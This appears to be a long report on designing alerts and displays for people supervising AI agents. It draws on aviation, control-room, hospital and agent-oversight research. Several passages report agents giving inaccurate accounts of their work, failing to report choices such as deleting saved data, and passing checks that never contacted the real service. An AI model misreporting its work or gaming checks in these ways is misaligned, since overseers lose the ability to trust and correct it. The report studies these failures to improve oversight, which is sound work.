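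Analysts may not want a verdict from the AI. Conklin and colleagues cite a study of analysts in a working security centre, who used language models mainly to make sense of alerts and gather context, and seldom to make the final decision. The study recommended showing analysts evidence instead of recommendations. A list of recent logins, for example, might save an analyst ten minutes of searching. Given only an unsupported verdict of "harmless", the analyst would have to do that search or trust the model.

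Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the number of alerts to how busy the person is. On a submarine, the system would estimate workload from the vessel's depth, nearby traffic and recent manoeuvres, and hold back low-value alerts when the crew was busy. It would estimate the risk of an intrusion separately. During a routine communications session, for example, the crew has time but the network is more exposed, so the system would show more alerts. In a crowded shallow passage, the crew is busy and an intrusion could do the most damage, so the system would hold back minor alerts but still show serious ones.

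The researchers haven't yet tested whether these signals predict how well people review alerts. They recognize that a crew could become too reliant on a system that handles more on its own when they are busy. Their design records every alert it withholds and requires people to review a sample regularly. A firm that cuts its alerts from 858 to 48 needs something similar, because most of the real problems it doesn't see will be among the 810 alerts it removed or the thousands of actions that never raised one.

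## Showing routine success without hiding problems

Even when alerts are rare, designers must decide what the display shows between them. A nearly blank screen makes an alert easy to spot, but it shows the supervisor little about what the system is doing and may look the same if the monitoring has stopped working. Aircraft makers and process plants have handled this problem in different ways.

### Unlit cockpits

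On most of the buttons above an Airbus pilot's head, no light means the system is working normally. An amber light marks a fault, and a white one shows that the crew has switched something out of its normal setting. Pilots call this a dark cockpit. On an uneventful flight most of the panel is unlit, so one amber light stands out among dozens of buttons.

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's certification rule for airliner alerts, section 25.1322, ranks them by how soon the crew must respond. A red warning requires an immediate response, an amber or yellow caution requires immediate attention but a later response, and an advisory may require no response. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing.

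An alert that helps in cruise can do harm during take-off, because a crew that brakes at high speed for a minor fault may run off the end of the runway. Airbus's A320 therefore holds back less important alerts from 80 knots on the runway until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet. An engine fire warning still appears immediately, and an alert for a lesser fault appears afterwards if the fault persists. Under Airbus's training manual, pilots should treat any alert that appears during this period as significant.

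In a dark cockpit, speed, altitude and engine readings stay on the screens throughout the flight, and the pilots keep checking them. A test switch also lights all the indicator lamps at once, so the crew can tell whether a lamp is off because the system is healthy or because the bulb is dead. If a firm gave the supervisor of its AI agents an empty screen, with no running figures and no way to test the alerts, the supervisor could not tell from it whether the agents were working normally or the alerts had failed.

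### Overview displays in control rooms

Control rooms usually keep the plant's normal state in view on an overview display that operators can read at a glance. *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design for Control Room Operator Level 1* (Vargas, 2015) compared three such displays for an oil refinery, with 16 experienced operators using each.

The Calm Water display draws the plant as a flat line, with a peak or trough and a coloured tag only where a gauge has left its normal range. Heat Map gives every gauge a coloured box and a strip showing its last six minutes, with grey for normal. Visual Thesaurus imitates traditional dials and outlines abnormal ones in colour. The operators had to click the right button whenever a gauge changed state, while also looking after an unrelated simulated system.

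| | Calm Water | Heat Map | Visual Thesaurus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes detected | 34.9% | 27.9% | 26.8% |
| Average response time | 27 seconds | 29 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Score on questions about the plant, first trial | 23% | 41% | 37% |
| Score on questions about the plant, second trial | 44% | 39% | 46% |

Leaving normal gauges untagged seems to have helped operators find the abnormal ones. At first, the operators using that display knew less about the plant as a whole, but they had largely caught up by the second trial, so they may just have needed practice with it.

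The displays also differed in two other ways, either of which could explain some of the gap in detection. Calm Water put a button's label in bold when its gauge went wrong, while Heat Map changed shade gradually, so operators had to judge when a gauge had crossed from abnormal to alarm. The pace was also extreme, with 24 to 47 changes in nine minutes, when the usual guidance for plants is about two alarms every ten minutes. The results therefore apply better to an alarm flood than to a quiet shift, when an overview serves a different purpose.

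On a quiet shift, an overview can show a problem developing before it sets off an alarm. Smallman and Cook (2013) argue in *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems* that displays centred on alarms lead people to start diagnosing a problem only after it has appeared, and under time pressure. Smallman and Cook designed a small icon that shows whether a reading is above or below normal, which way it is moving and whether it is getting worse. But someone has to choose the right readings to track, and a bad choice may delay the discovery of a problem elsewhere.

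Operators also make their own indicators when a display doesn't give them what they need. For *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye* (2000), Mumaw, Roth and colleagues watched operators at two nuclear plants during normal running. The hard part of monitoring was picking out what mattered, since some equipment is always under repair and some alarms are always on. An operator might leave the door of a chart recorder open as a reminder to watch it, or move an alarm's limit so that the alarm would sound when a tank reached a certain level. Smallman and Cook describe nuclear operators who printed their screens and wrote later readings on the printouts, because the display didn't show how values had changed.

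These habits suggest that a supervisor of AI agents should be able to add a temporary alert, such as one that goes off when an agent starts work on the customer database. A designer could not know in advance when a supervisor would need that alert.

### When silence means the monitor has failed

On 14 August 2003, a power cut hit about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced it to Ohio in its final report (2004). At the utility FirstEnergy, the control room's alarm software stalled just after 2.14 p.m. It produced no more alarms that afternoon, and the operators got no warning that it had stopped.

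The computer running the alarm software failed at 2.41, and its backup failed 13 minutes later. An automatic page alerted the computer support staff, who restarted the machines but didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working again. Three major transmission lines sagged into trees and shut down between 3.05 and 3.42. Callers from outside the control room reported trouble, but the operators discounted the reports because their own system showed no alarms. They didn't recognize that their computers were at fault until about 3.42, nearly an hour and a half after the last alarm. The uncontrolled cascade of failures began 24 minutes later.

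The task force also blamed untrimmed trees and FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, so working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. But the operators would at least have known they were losing lines. The control room also had no map board, a large wall diagram of lines and power stations that many utilities use. A map board might have shown the operators the lost lines without an alarm.

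Reducing the number of alerts makes a broken detector harder to notice, because silence becomes normal. The invented firm's detector raises 109 alerts a day, or about one every 13 minutes if the agents work around the clock. If alerts arrive at random, only about 1 per cent of hours would pass without one, so a quiet hour is a good reason to check the detector. If the firm raised the threshold until only two or three alerts came through each day, about 90 per cent of hours would be silent, and the supervisor would learn almost nothing from one more.

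The remedy is a regular signal that the detector is still working, which engineers call a heartbeat. If the firm's detector sent one every minute and a warning appeared after three were missed, the agents would take about 20 unchecked actions before anyone knew the detector had failed. If the failure went unnoticed for as long as FirstEnergy's operators went without alarms, the agents would take about 600.

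The heartbeat has to come from the part that might fail. FirstEnergy's computer kept running for almost half an hour after the alarm software on it had stalled, so a heartbeat from the computer would have been falsely reassuring. A separate machine should monitor the heartbeat, because a crash that stops the detector could also stop a warning program on the same machine.

A timestamp and a count catch failures that a heartbeat can miss. The timestamp should give the age of the latest action the detector has examined, since a clock on the screen can keep running while the data behind it is hours old. The count should appear beside a total from another source. If the screen shows 4,210 actions checked but the agents' own logs list 4,900, the detector may be running correctly but receiving nothing from one group of agents.

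### "Read 3 files"

In February 2026, developers objected to a change in what Claude Code shows while it works. It used to name each file it read, but version 2.1.20 replaced the names with lines such as "Read 3 files" and put the details behind a keyboard shortcut.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, explained the reasons on Hacker News. When the tool first came out, the agent could run for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By the time he wrote, it often ran for minutes, hours or even days, and users had complained that the output was overwhelming. Anthropic had tried the shorter display internally for more than a month, and he said most users preferred it.

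According to *« Suppression idiote d'informations précieuses »*, a report on the French site Developpez, developers wanted the file names back for security, to see whether the agent was working from the wrong files, and to check past activity by scrolling back. A chief technology officer on Hacker News explained that a file with "payment" in its name might belong to an entirely different part of the business. Seeing the names in the first few seconds let the officer confirm that the agent was looking in the right place and then turn to another session. Others asked what use the number of files was.

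Cherny first pointed people to the existing verbose mode, which many found far too noisy. Anthropic then changed that mode to show the file names but keep the agent's reasoning and other details behind the shortcut. The short version remained the default. Some developers still thought verbose mode showed all the old output, and Cherny conceded that Anthropic should probably have renamed it.

The developers' objection to the count seems right. A count is useful if the reader knows what it should be, as with records copied from one database to another. Nobody knows how many files an agent ought to read, so "Read 3 files" can't look wrong. The names of the files can look wrong, and three names take up little room. A list of 400 names would be no better than a count, but the display could group the files by folder and name any that contain passwords.

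Neither side measured how many mistakes people caught with each display. The complaints came from people who cared enough to write, and Anthropic relied on what users preferred. Preference is a poor guide to which display works better. Smallman and Cook describe experiments in which even experts preferred realistic three-dimensional symbols for ships and aircraft, but identified them more slowly and less accurately than simpler ones.

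### Summaries that reassure

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find an agent's mistakes from a record of its work. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system in which an agent operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could read a full record with descriptions, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had failed to find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Another participant trusted a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart when the cart contained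 only two.

Participants found the full record repetitive and tiring, so the researchers tried three shorter versions. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the written summary and 65 per cent with the specification.

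Those percentages represent 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, and each version had its own tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. The participants' written comments are more informative, and show that several accepted a wrong answer because the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried it out properly.

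For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues connected the specification to the full record, so that clicking a requirement or an assumption opened the relevant evidence. It also marked requirements as met, contradicted or unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record:

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
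| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Judging by the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because participants rejected two correct answers with the ordinary record and none with the new display. When they caught an error, they were about 40 seconds quicker with the new display, although with so few people this could be chance. When they missed one, they were more confident with the new display that the agent was right.

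The ticks may partly explain this. The researchers prepared the display by hand but relied on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Someone in a hurry could easily mistake that for an independent check. On the other hand, participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Few people would do that at work, so the study could have hidden a benefit of the new display.

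Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions. An agent that computes the aquarium savings has to decide whether the family lives in Washington State, which affects the price. Asking the user about every such choice would be exhausting, but listing the assumption lets the user correct it afterwards. When the list was very short, some participants suspected that the agent had left things out.

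### Choices that never reach the display

An agent can fail to report an assumption because it didn't identify it as one. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether a second AI model can find the important choices that a coding agent made but didn't report to the user.

One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to a decision the agent had made, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The researchers cut each record off before the objection and asked eight models to find the decision. Given the ordinary record, the models identified at least one relevant piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of sessions. A program that groups each request with the actions and responses that followed it raised this to between 37 and 61 per cent. For three of the models, the average success rate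 with the ordinary record fell from 67 per cent on the shortest third of records to 42 per cent on the longest third.

In another part of the work, Sun and colleagues made five changes to each of 100 programs so that they no longer matched their documentation but still passed all their existing tests. For example, a program might now give credit for a roughly right answer when the documentation required an exact match. A detector that relied on the tests would raise no alert. AI judges scored the eight models' explanations of the changes between 0.13 and 0.69 out of 1, so a second model can provide useful warnings but can't guarantee that a summary is complete.

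The researchers also added review steps to Codex for five research tasks. In one, the agent's checks of a connection to an online service passed because they reused a stored response and never contacted the service. In another, an apparent improvement came from test material that had leaked into the training data. Codex mentioned the main problem in all five tasks with the review steps and in none without them. These five illustrative cases are too few to estimate how often the review would work.

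### Dashboards for several agents

The display problem grows when one person runs several agents. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly did this. The developers kept several windows open and looked for spinning icons that had stopped, but still found agents that had been waiting for an answer for some time. In Cummings and Mitchell's aircraft simulation, problems that nobody noticed accounted for most of the waiting.

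ParallelPilot puts each agent's task on a card. The card is blue while the agent works, turns yellow and displays the question when the agent needs an answer, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. A one-line summary describes what the agent is doing, a longer one records its decisions, and a button opens the agent's window. In a test, 16 developers each had 20 minutes for six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for six similar tasks without it. They completed 63 per cent more tasks per minute with the tool, and their average peak number of agents rose from 2.3 to 3.3.

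However, they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. The study didn't ask them to review or merge the finished code, so it can't show whether the faster work contained more mistakes. Some of the gain probably came from the tool's planning screen, which warned when two tasks would change the same file, and this warning may have helped more than the dashboard did.

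*Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that separates what an agent has shown from what it has estimated. The dark part of each project's progress bar represents results for which an agent has supplied files as evidence, and the lighter part represents an earlier estimate, shown with its date. If one of those files later changes, the dashboard keeps the last valid figure and flags the project. In one real project, all 30 component checks had passed, but the bar stood at 25 per cent because nobody had finished putting the components together.

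About 30 members of the researchers' laboratory use the dashboard, but nobody has yet compared it with a simpler list in a controlled test. The dashboard checks that the evidence exists and hasn't changed, but not whether it is right, so an agent that ran the wrong experiment 23 times could still pass by supplying 23 genuine files.

### What a short display should keep

Suppose one of the firm's agents spends a night moving customer records to a new database. In the morning its supervisor could read "Migration complete, all tests passed". The following summary is not much longer:

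| What the supervisor sees | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Permanently deleted the old activity log | Checking at once whether anyone still needs it |
| Copied 48,210 of 48,213 records | Asking what happened to the other three |
| Assumed that 1,204 customers with no country listed are in Britain | Correcting a guess before it affects their bills |
| Not tested: signing in with an old password | Testing it before customers arrive |

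The deletion comes first because a delay in noticing it could do the most harm. It is also irreversible, so it should have needed approval beforehand. The count includes a total, so the supervisor can see any shortfall. The assumption is listed with the number of customers it affects, which helps the supervisor decide whether to look into it. The untested requirement is marked as open, because a tick might suggest somebody had checked it.

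Each line of the summary should link directly to the evidence behind it, such as the command that deleted the log, the three missing records, or the list of 1,204 customers. If checking an assumption means searching through a night's output, most people won't do it. The link should lead to the original record rather than a longer summary by the same agent, which could repeat the same mistake.

Ordinary software should produce these lines where possible. A database can count records, and a command log can show what the agent deleted. Assumptions are harder because the agent or another model has to identify them, and AgentMonBench suggests that both will miss some. The supervisor should therefore treat the list of assumptions as incomplete and occasionally read the full record of a job whose summary looks normal.

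## How people respond when most alerts are false

Even when a firm designs its alerts well, someone has to open them. At the invented firm, about 92% of alerts are false, so the supervisor soon learns that the next one is probably false too. Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond when they expect an alert to be false.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

The name "cry-wolf effect" comes from *Cry Wolf* (1984), a book of experiments by Shlomo Breznitz. Breznitz threatened people with an electric shock, gave them a series of warnings, and studied how false alarms affected their fear and efforts to protect themselves. These effects can occur separately, since a person who no longer feels frightened may still take an easy precaution, and a supervisor can open an alert without feeling alarmed.

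In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90 per cent of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter. The other 10 per cent responded to all or none. According to Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, this smaller group tended to answer every alarm when 75 per cent were true and to ignore every alarm when 25 per cent were.

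Probability matching also occurs outside alarm monitoring. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe it as an extreme form of a general human tendency to spread choices even when this lowers the total reward. If a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time, someone who always bets on heads wins 75 per cent of the bets, while someone who bets on heads 75 per cent of the time and tails the rest wins only 62.5 per cent.

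With alerts, matching can cost far more, because a miss is usually much more expensive than a false alarm. The firm's supervisor gets 109 alerts a day, of which nine are real. Suppose again that a false alarm takes three minutes to check and a miss takes 50 hours to repair, and that opening a real alert always prevents the harm:

| | Opens every alert | Matches (opens 9 of 109) | Ignores every alert |
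|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on false alarms | 5 hours | 25 minutes | None |
| Real problems ignored | 0 | 8.3 | 9 |
| Time spent on repairs | 0 | 413 hours | 450 hours |

Matching saves less than five hours of checking but adds 413 hours of repairs. Ignoring every alert would make sense only if a miss took less than about 33 minutes to repair, and then it would also be better than matching. Opening some of the alerts makes sense only if the supervisor can tell which ones are likely to be real without opening them, or doesn't have time to open them all.

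People ignore fewer alarms if they can check them. Schuler reviews four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task. When they had no way to check an alarm, most people either answered or ignored at least 90 per cent of alarms. Evidently, people don't always show the matching that Bliss and colleagues found. When participants could look up whether an alarm was true, they ignored far fewer, even if looking it up took more effort. But they began ignoring alarms again when the other task became more demanding. A supervisor with a quick way to check each alert may therefore stop using it on a busy day.

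### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

People can stop trusting a detector's alerts, its silence, or both. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert arrives, and reliance as the tendency to hold off when there is none.

In theory, compliance should depend on precision, which is 9 in 109 at the invented firm, and reliance should depend on the share of silences that are correct, which is 9,890 in 9,891. False alarms should therefore make the supervisor slower to act on alerts, and misses should make them less willing to trust silence. A supervisor who no longer trusts silence will go back to reading the agents' logs, which takes up the time that exception-first monitoring was supposed to save.

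A 2006 experiment by Dixon and Wickens, described by Schuler, fitted this theory fairly well. Participants flew simulated missions while an alarm helped them watch for system failures. They did worse at dealing with failures when the alarm gave false alerts. When it missed failures, their other tasks suffered, presumably because they were watching the gauges themselves.

A year later, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that the two effects partly overlapped. Misses affected only reliance, but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. False alarms are easy to see, so they may lower people's opinion of the whole system. But they aren't always worse than misses. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a traffic alert that was right 75 per cent of the time. The pilots did better when it gave four false alarms for every miss than when the two errors were equally common.

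Schuler combined the results of many such experiments. People more often acted on alerts without checking when precision was higher, and more often trusted silence when it was more accurate. They checked more as either figure fell. They appeared to respond more strongly to inaccurate silence than to false alerts, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

These experiments probably exaggerate how quickly people at work lose trust in silence. In Schuler's experiments, participants found out after each trial whether the automation had been right, so they learned about its misses as well as its false alarms. The firm's supervisor sees every false alarm but may never hear about a miss, and so could easily end up trusting the alerts too little and the silence too much.

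### The 70 per cent estimate

Designers would like to know how bad an alerting system can be before people would do better without it. Wickens and Dixon gave a much-quoted answer in 2007: about 70 per cent reliability. Here reliability means the share of all events that the system classifies correctly:

reliability = (catches + correct silences) ÷ all events

Researchers collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working alone. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scores were 2 or −2, in studies that tested several levels of reliability. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70 per cent reliability (95 per cent confidence interval 63 to 77).

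Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was considering whether to show controllers more warnings of possible conflicts between aircraft. They dropped several studies that lacked a proper comparison, added three others, and measured the size of each effect, not just whether it was significant. Their line crossed zero at 65 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent, so this only weakly supports the earlier result.

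Only two of Rein and colleagues' 12 studies showed any harm from an aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. One was the 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, in which the false-alarm-prone system flagged 80 per cent of harmless events. Without those two studies, the line would not have had a crossing point. Rein and colleagues also looked for a similar threshold for precision, but they found no reliable relationship between precision and performance.

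Even an exact reliability threshold would be of little use for rare events, because reliability includes the times a system correctly raises no alert. The invented firm's detector is right about 99 per cent of the time, although most of its alerts are false. A detector that never raised an alert would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with the FAA's conflict warnings, whose reliability was above the 65 per cent threshold if the researchers counted all the correct silences and below it if they counted none.

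The comparison with working alone doesn't apply to the firm either. People in the experiments could see all the raw information and do the task without help, but the firm's supervisor would need 167 hours to look at one day's actions. A poor detector may therefore still be much better than none.

### Alarms in intensive care

Hospital monitors can produce many false alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for all 461 patients in five adult intensive-care units over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

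Four nurse researchers examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. When two of them independently judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95 per cent. One patient accounted for 5,725 of the alarms, but even if all of those were false, about 80 per cent of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many true alarms didn't call for treatment. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm each time. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, but all 12 were life-threatening, so waiting 30 seconds to sound the alarm would be too long. Waiting ten seconds would have removed 85 per cent of these alarms and kept all 12 dangerous ones, but staff would have heard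 those ten seconds later.

Some of the false alarms could have been avoided without any such compromise. The monitors recorded seven electrical views of the heart but didn't make full use of them. When the researchers examined these views for false alarms of a stopped heart, they found a visible heartbeat in at least one view in 91 per cent of the cases they checked. Other alarms came from settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute and the alarm limit was 130, so the monitor produced 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate in six days.

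Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure how staff responded, so their figures can't show how many real emergencies staff ignored. They also describe a patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### Drug alerts and reminders

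Doctors dismiss most of the alerts that appear when they prescribe drugs. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which the share dismissed, called the override rate, ranged from 49 to 96 per cent. An override can be reasonable, for example when the doctor knows that a patient has taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble. But some overrides have led to serious harm, including deaths.

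Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for these high rates. One was overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. They used three and a half years of records on 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. The records contained about 1.3 million reminders, such as to offer a vaccine, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

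The results favoured overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

If each added reminder really does cut the acceptance rate by 30 per cent, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians act on. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20 per cent of them, or 0.6 per visit. A fourth reminder would lower the rate to 14 per cent and the total to 0.56, and a fifth would lower the total to 0.49. An extra reminder about something minor would then make clinicians less likely to act on the others.

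However, the study compared different clinicians and didn't change the number of reminders that anyone received. Ignoring reminders could also cause the repeats, since a reminder may well return at the next visit if nobody orders the test. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88 per cent of its repeats, compared with 52 per cent for those who had accepted it.

Ancker and colleagues had enough data on only six new reminders to test for desensitization. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of them, a flu vaccine reminder that probably became less useful as patients got vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

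One result suggests that people are more likely to accept an alert when it gives them new information. Doctors and nurse practitioners both accepted fewer than one drug alert in a hundred, but nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept one, even after adjusting for how ill their patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that this may be because nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology, so they are more likely to learn something from the alert.

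### Whether patients benefit from fewer alarms

When a hospital reduces alerts, a fall in the override rate is weak evidence that staff are paying more attention. In one study that Ancker and colleagues cite, a hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts and its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 per cent. The rate could have fallen this much without any pharmacist changing their behaviour. If pharmacists override 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86 per cent.

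Reducing the number of alarms doesn't necessarily help patients either. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis in which lengthening the delay before an alarm from 5 to 15 seconds would have removed 70 per cent of alarms. But the analysis used stored data and didn't measure patient outcomes, so it can't show whether the delay would have harmed anyone or whether staff would have responded better to the remaining alarms.

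Recent reviews give little reason to think that newer systems have solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Some hospitals turned alarms off because nurses had found them exhausting. These counts don't show how large the effects were, but they suggest that monitoring more patients can easily create work without giving staff clear guidance.

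*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) lists three remedies for drug alerts: ranking them by severity, requiring a reason for overriding the most serious, and using machine learning to hide those that a particular doctor is likely to dismiss. Studies at single sites have found all three feasible, but that doesn't show that they prevent harm. A model that learns from a doctor's overrides may also hide alerts that the doctor is wrong to ignore.

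### Controllers who kept responding

Air traffic controllers provide the best evidence that frequent false alerts don't always lead people to ignore true ones. Their systems give a conflict alert when two aircraft appear likely to come too close within the next few minutes. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 of these alerts at five American facilities and found that 47 per cent were false. Controllers at facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond more slowly, and aircraft there did not come too close together more often.

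The air traffic controllers often acted before the alert appeared because they were already watching the aircraft on radar. The alert was a backup, so its false alarms did little harm. Acting early also makes it difficult to judge controllers by how often they responded to alerts. A 2007 FAA report found that most alerts got no response, but many were so brief that the problem must already have been resolved.

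With only five facilities, the study could have missed a modest effect. The controllers' alerts were also much more precise than those of the intensive-care monitors or the invented firm. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated a higher share of nuisance alerts in en-route control, which handles aircraft between airports. They put it at 62 per cent for conflict alerts and 91 per cent for low-altitude warnings. They inferred this from how long alerts lasted and how controllers responded, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 47 per cent.

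The result is only mildly reassuring for exception-first monitoring, because a controller who ignores an alert can still see the two aircraft, while a supervisor who sees only what the detector flags has no other way to notice the problem.

### Whether "fatigue" is the right word

The word "fatigue" suggests that people's attention wears out, like a muscle. But people may also ignore alerts because they have correctly learned that most of them are useless. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue and don't know how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. The possible causes make different predictions and call for different remedies:

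| Cause | What should happen | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention wears out | Responses decline during a shift and recover after a break, even if most alerts are real | Rest, shorter shifts or a change of task |
| Too many alerts compete for attention | Responses decline when more alerts arrive together | Fewer alerts |
| People learn that alerts are uninformative | Responses follow precision, and a break makes no difference | More precise alerts |

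Desensitization is harder to classify, because people can become overfamiliar with an alert even when they are well rested. Ancker and colleagues say that if desensitization were the main cause, hospitals could retire old alerts or change how they look. If an alert is usually false, a new look would probably help only until people learned that it was still usually false.

The laboratory studies mostly support the learning explanation, since people respond less when precision is lower. The evidence from Ancker and colleagues supports both overload and learning, because repeated reminders add to the number of alerts and usually tell the clinician nothing new. The evidence for tiredness is weaker. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses in Germany, and those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue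 than those who worked fewer. But the survey was small, and monthly working days are a poor measure of how tired someone is at the end of a night shift.

Some hospital staff distinguish alert fatigue from not relying on alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, one participant said the alerts in their electronic records were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". A fatigue questionnaire might give that hospital a good score even though its staff didn't rely on the alerts.

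Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many permission prompts in a single session. They may have been tired, or they may have learned from the harmless prompts to expect the next one to be harmless. Giving half the testers a break after 50 prompts would help separate these explanations, because rest should restore attention but not change what the testers have learned.

A system with few alerts, most of them false, would help show whether people ignore alerts because they have learned to distrust them or because they are overloaded. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes such a system in West Africa, which produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false. Controllers there received less than one alert a day on average, so if they ignored the alerts, neither tiredness nor overload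 could be the main reason. Limiting the number of alerts an hour, as process plants do, wouldn't help them.

Even if people have correctly learned that most alerts are false, ignoring them may be the wrong decision when a miss could cause serious harm. The person who saves time by ignoring an alert is often not the one who would be harmed. For example, when a nurse ignores an alarm to get on with other urgent work, the patient bears the risk.

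Telling people how often an alert is right can help them respond more appropriately. Schuler describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which participants used an imperfect aid to tell friendly soldiers from enemies. Those who knew how often its warnings were right relied on it more appropriately than those who didn't. In Schuler's own work, people who received such information adjusted slightly faster. But a supervisor who is told only that 8 per cent of alerts are real may decide to open 8 per cent of them, so the firm should also explain the consequences of missing a real one.

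## What people miss when nothing is flagged

A supervisor has reason to check the system now and then even when there are no alerts, because every detector misses something. The invented firm's detector misses one dangerous action a day, among 9,891 actions that raise no alert. That action is hard to find because attention declines during a long watch, people check a system less once it has worked steadily for a while, and they overlook things that rarely turn up. These effects often occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

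### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched, even though the observers were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, detection fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

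Many later experiments found a similar decline, usually with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. In especially demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes. Bainbridge's half hour is a generous limit, because most of the loss may have happened by then. Fifteen minutes would be safer for the riskiest part of an agent's first run on a live system.

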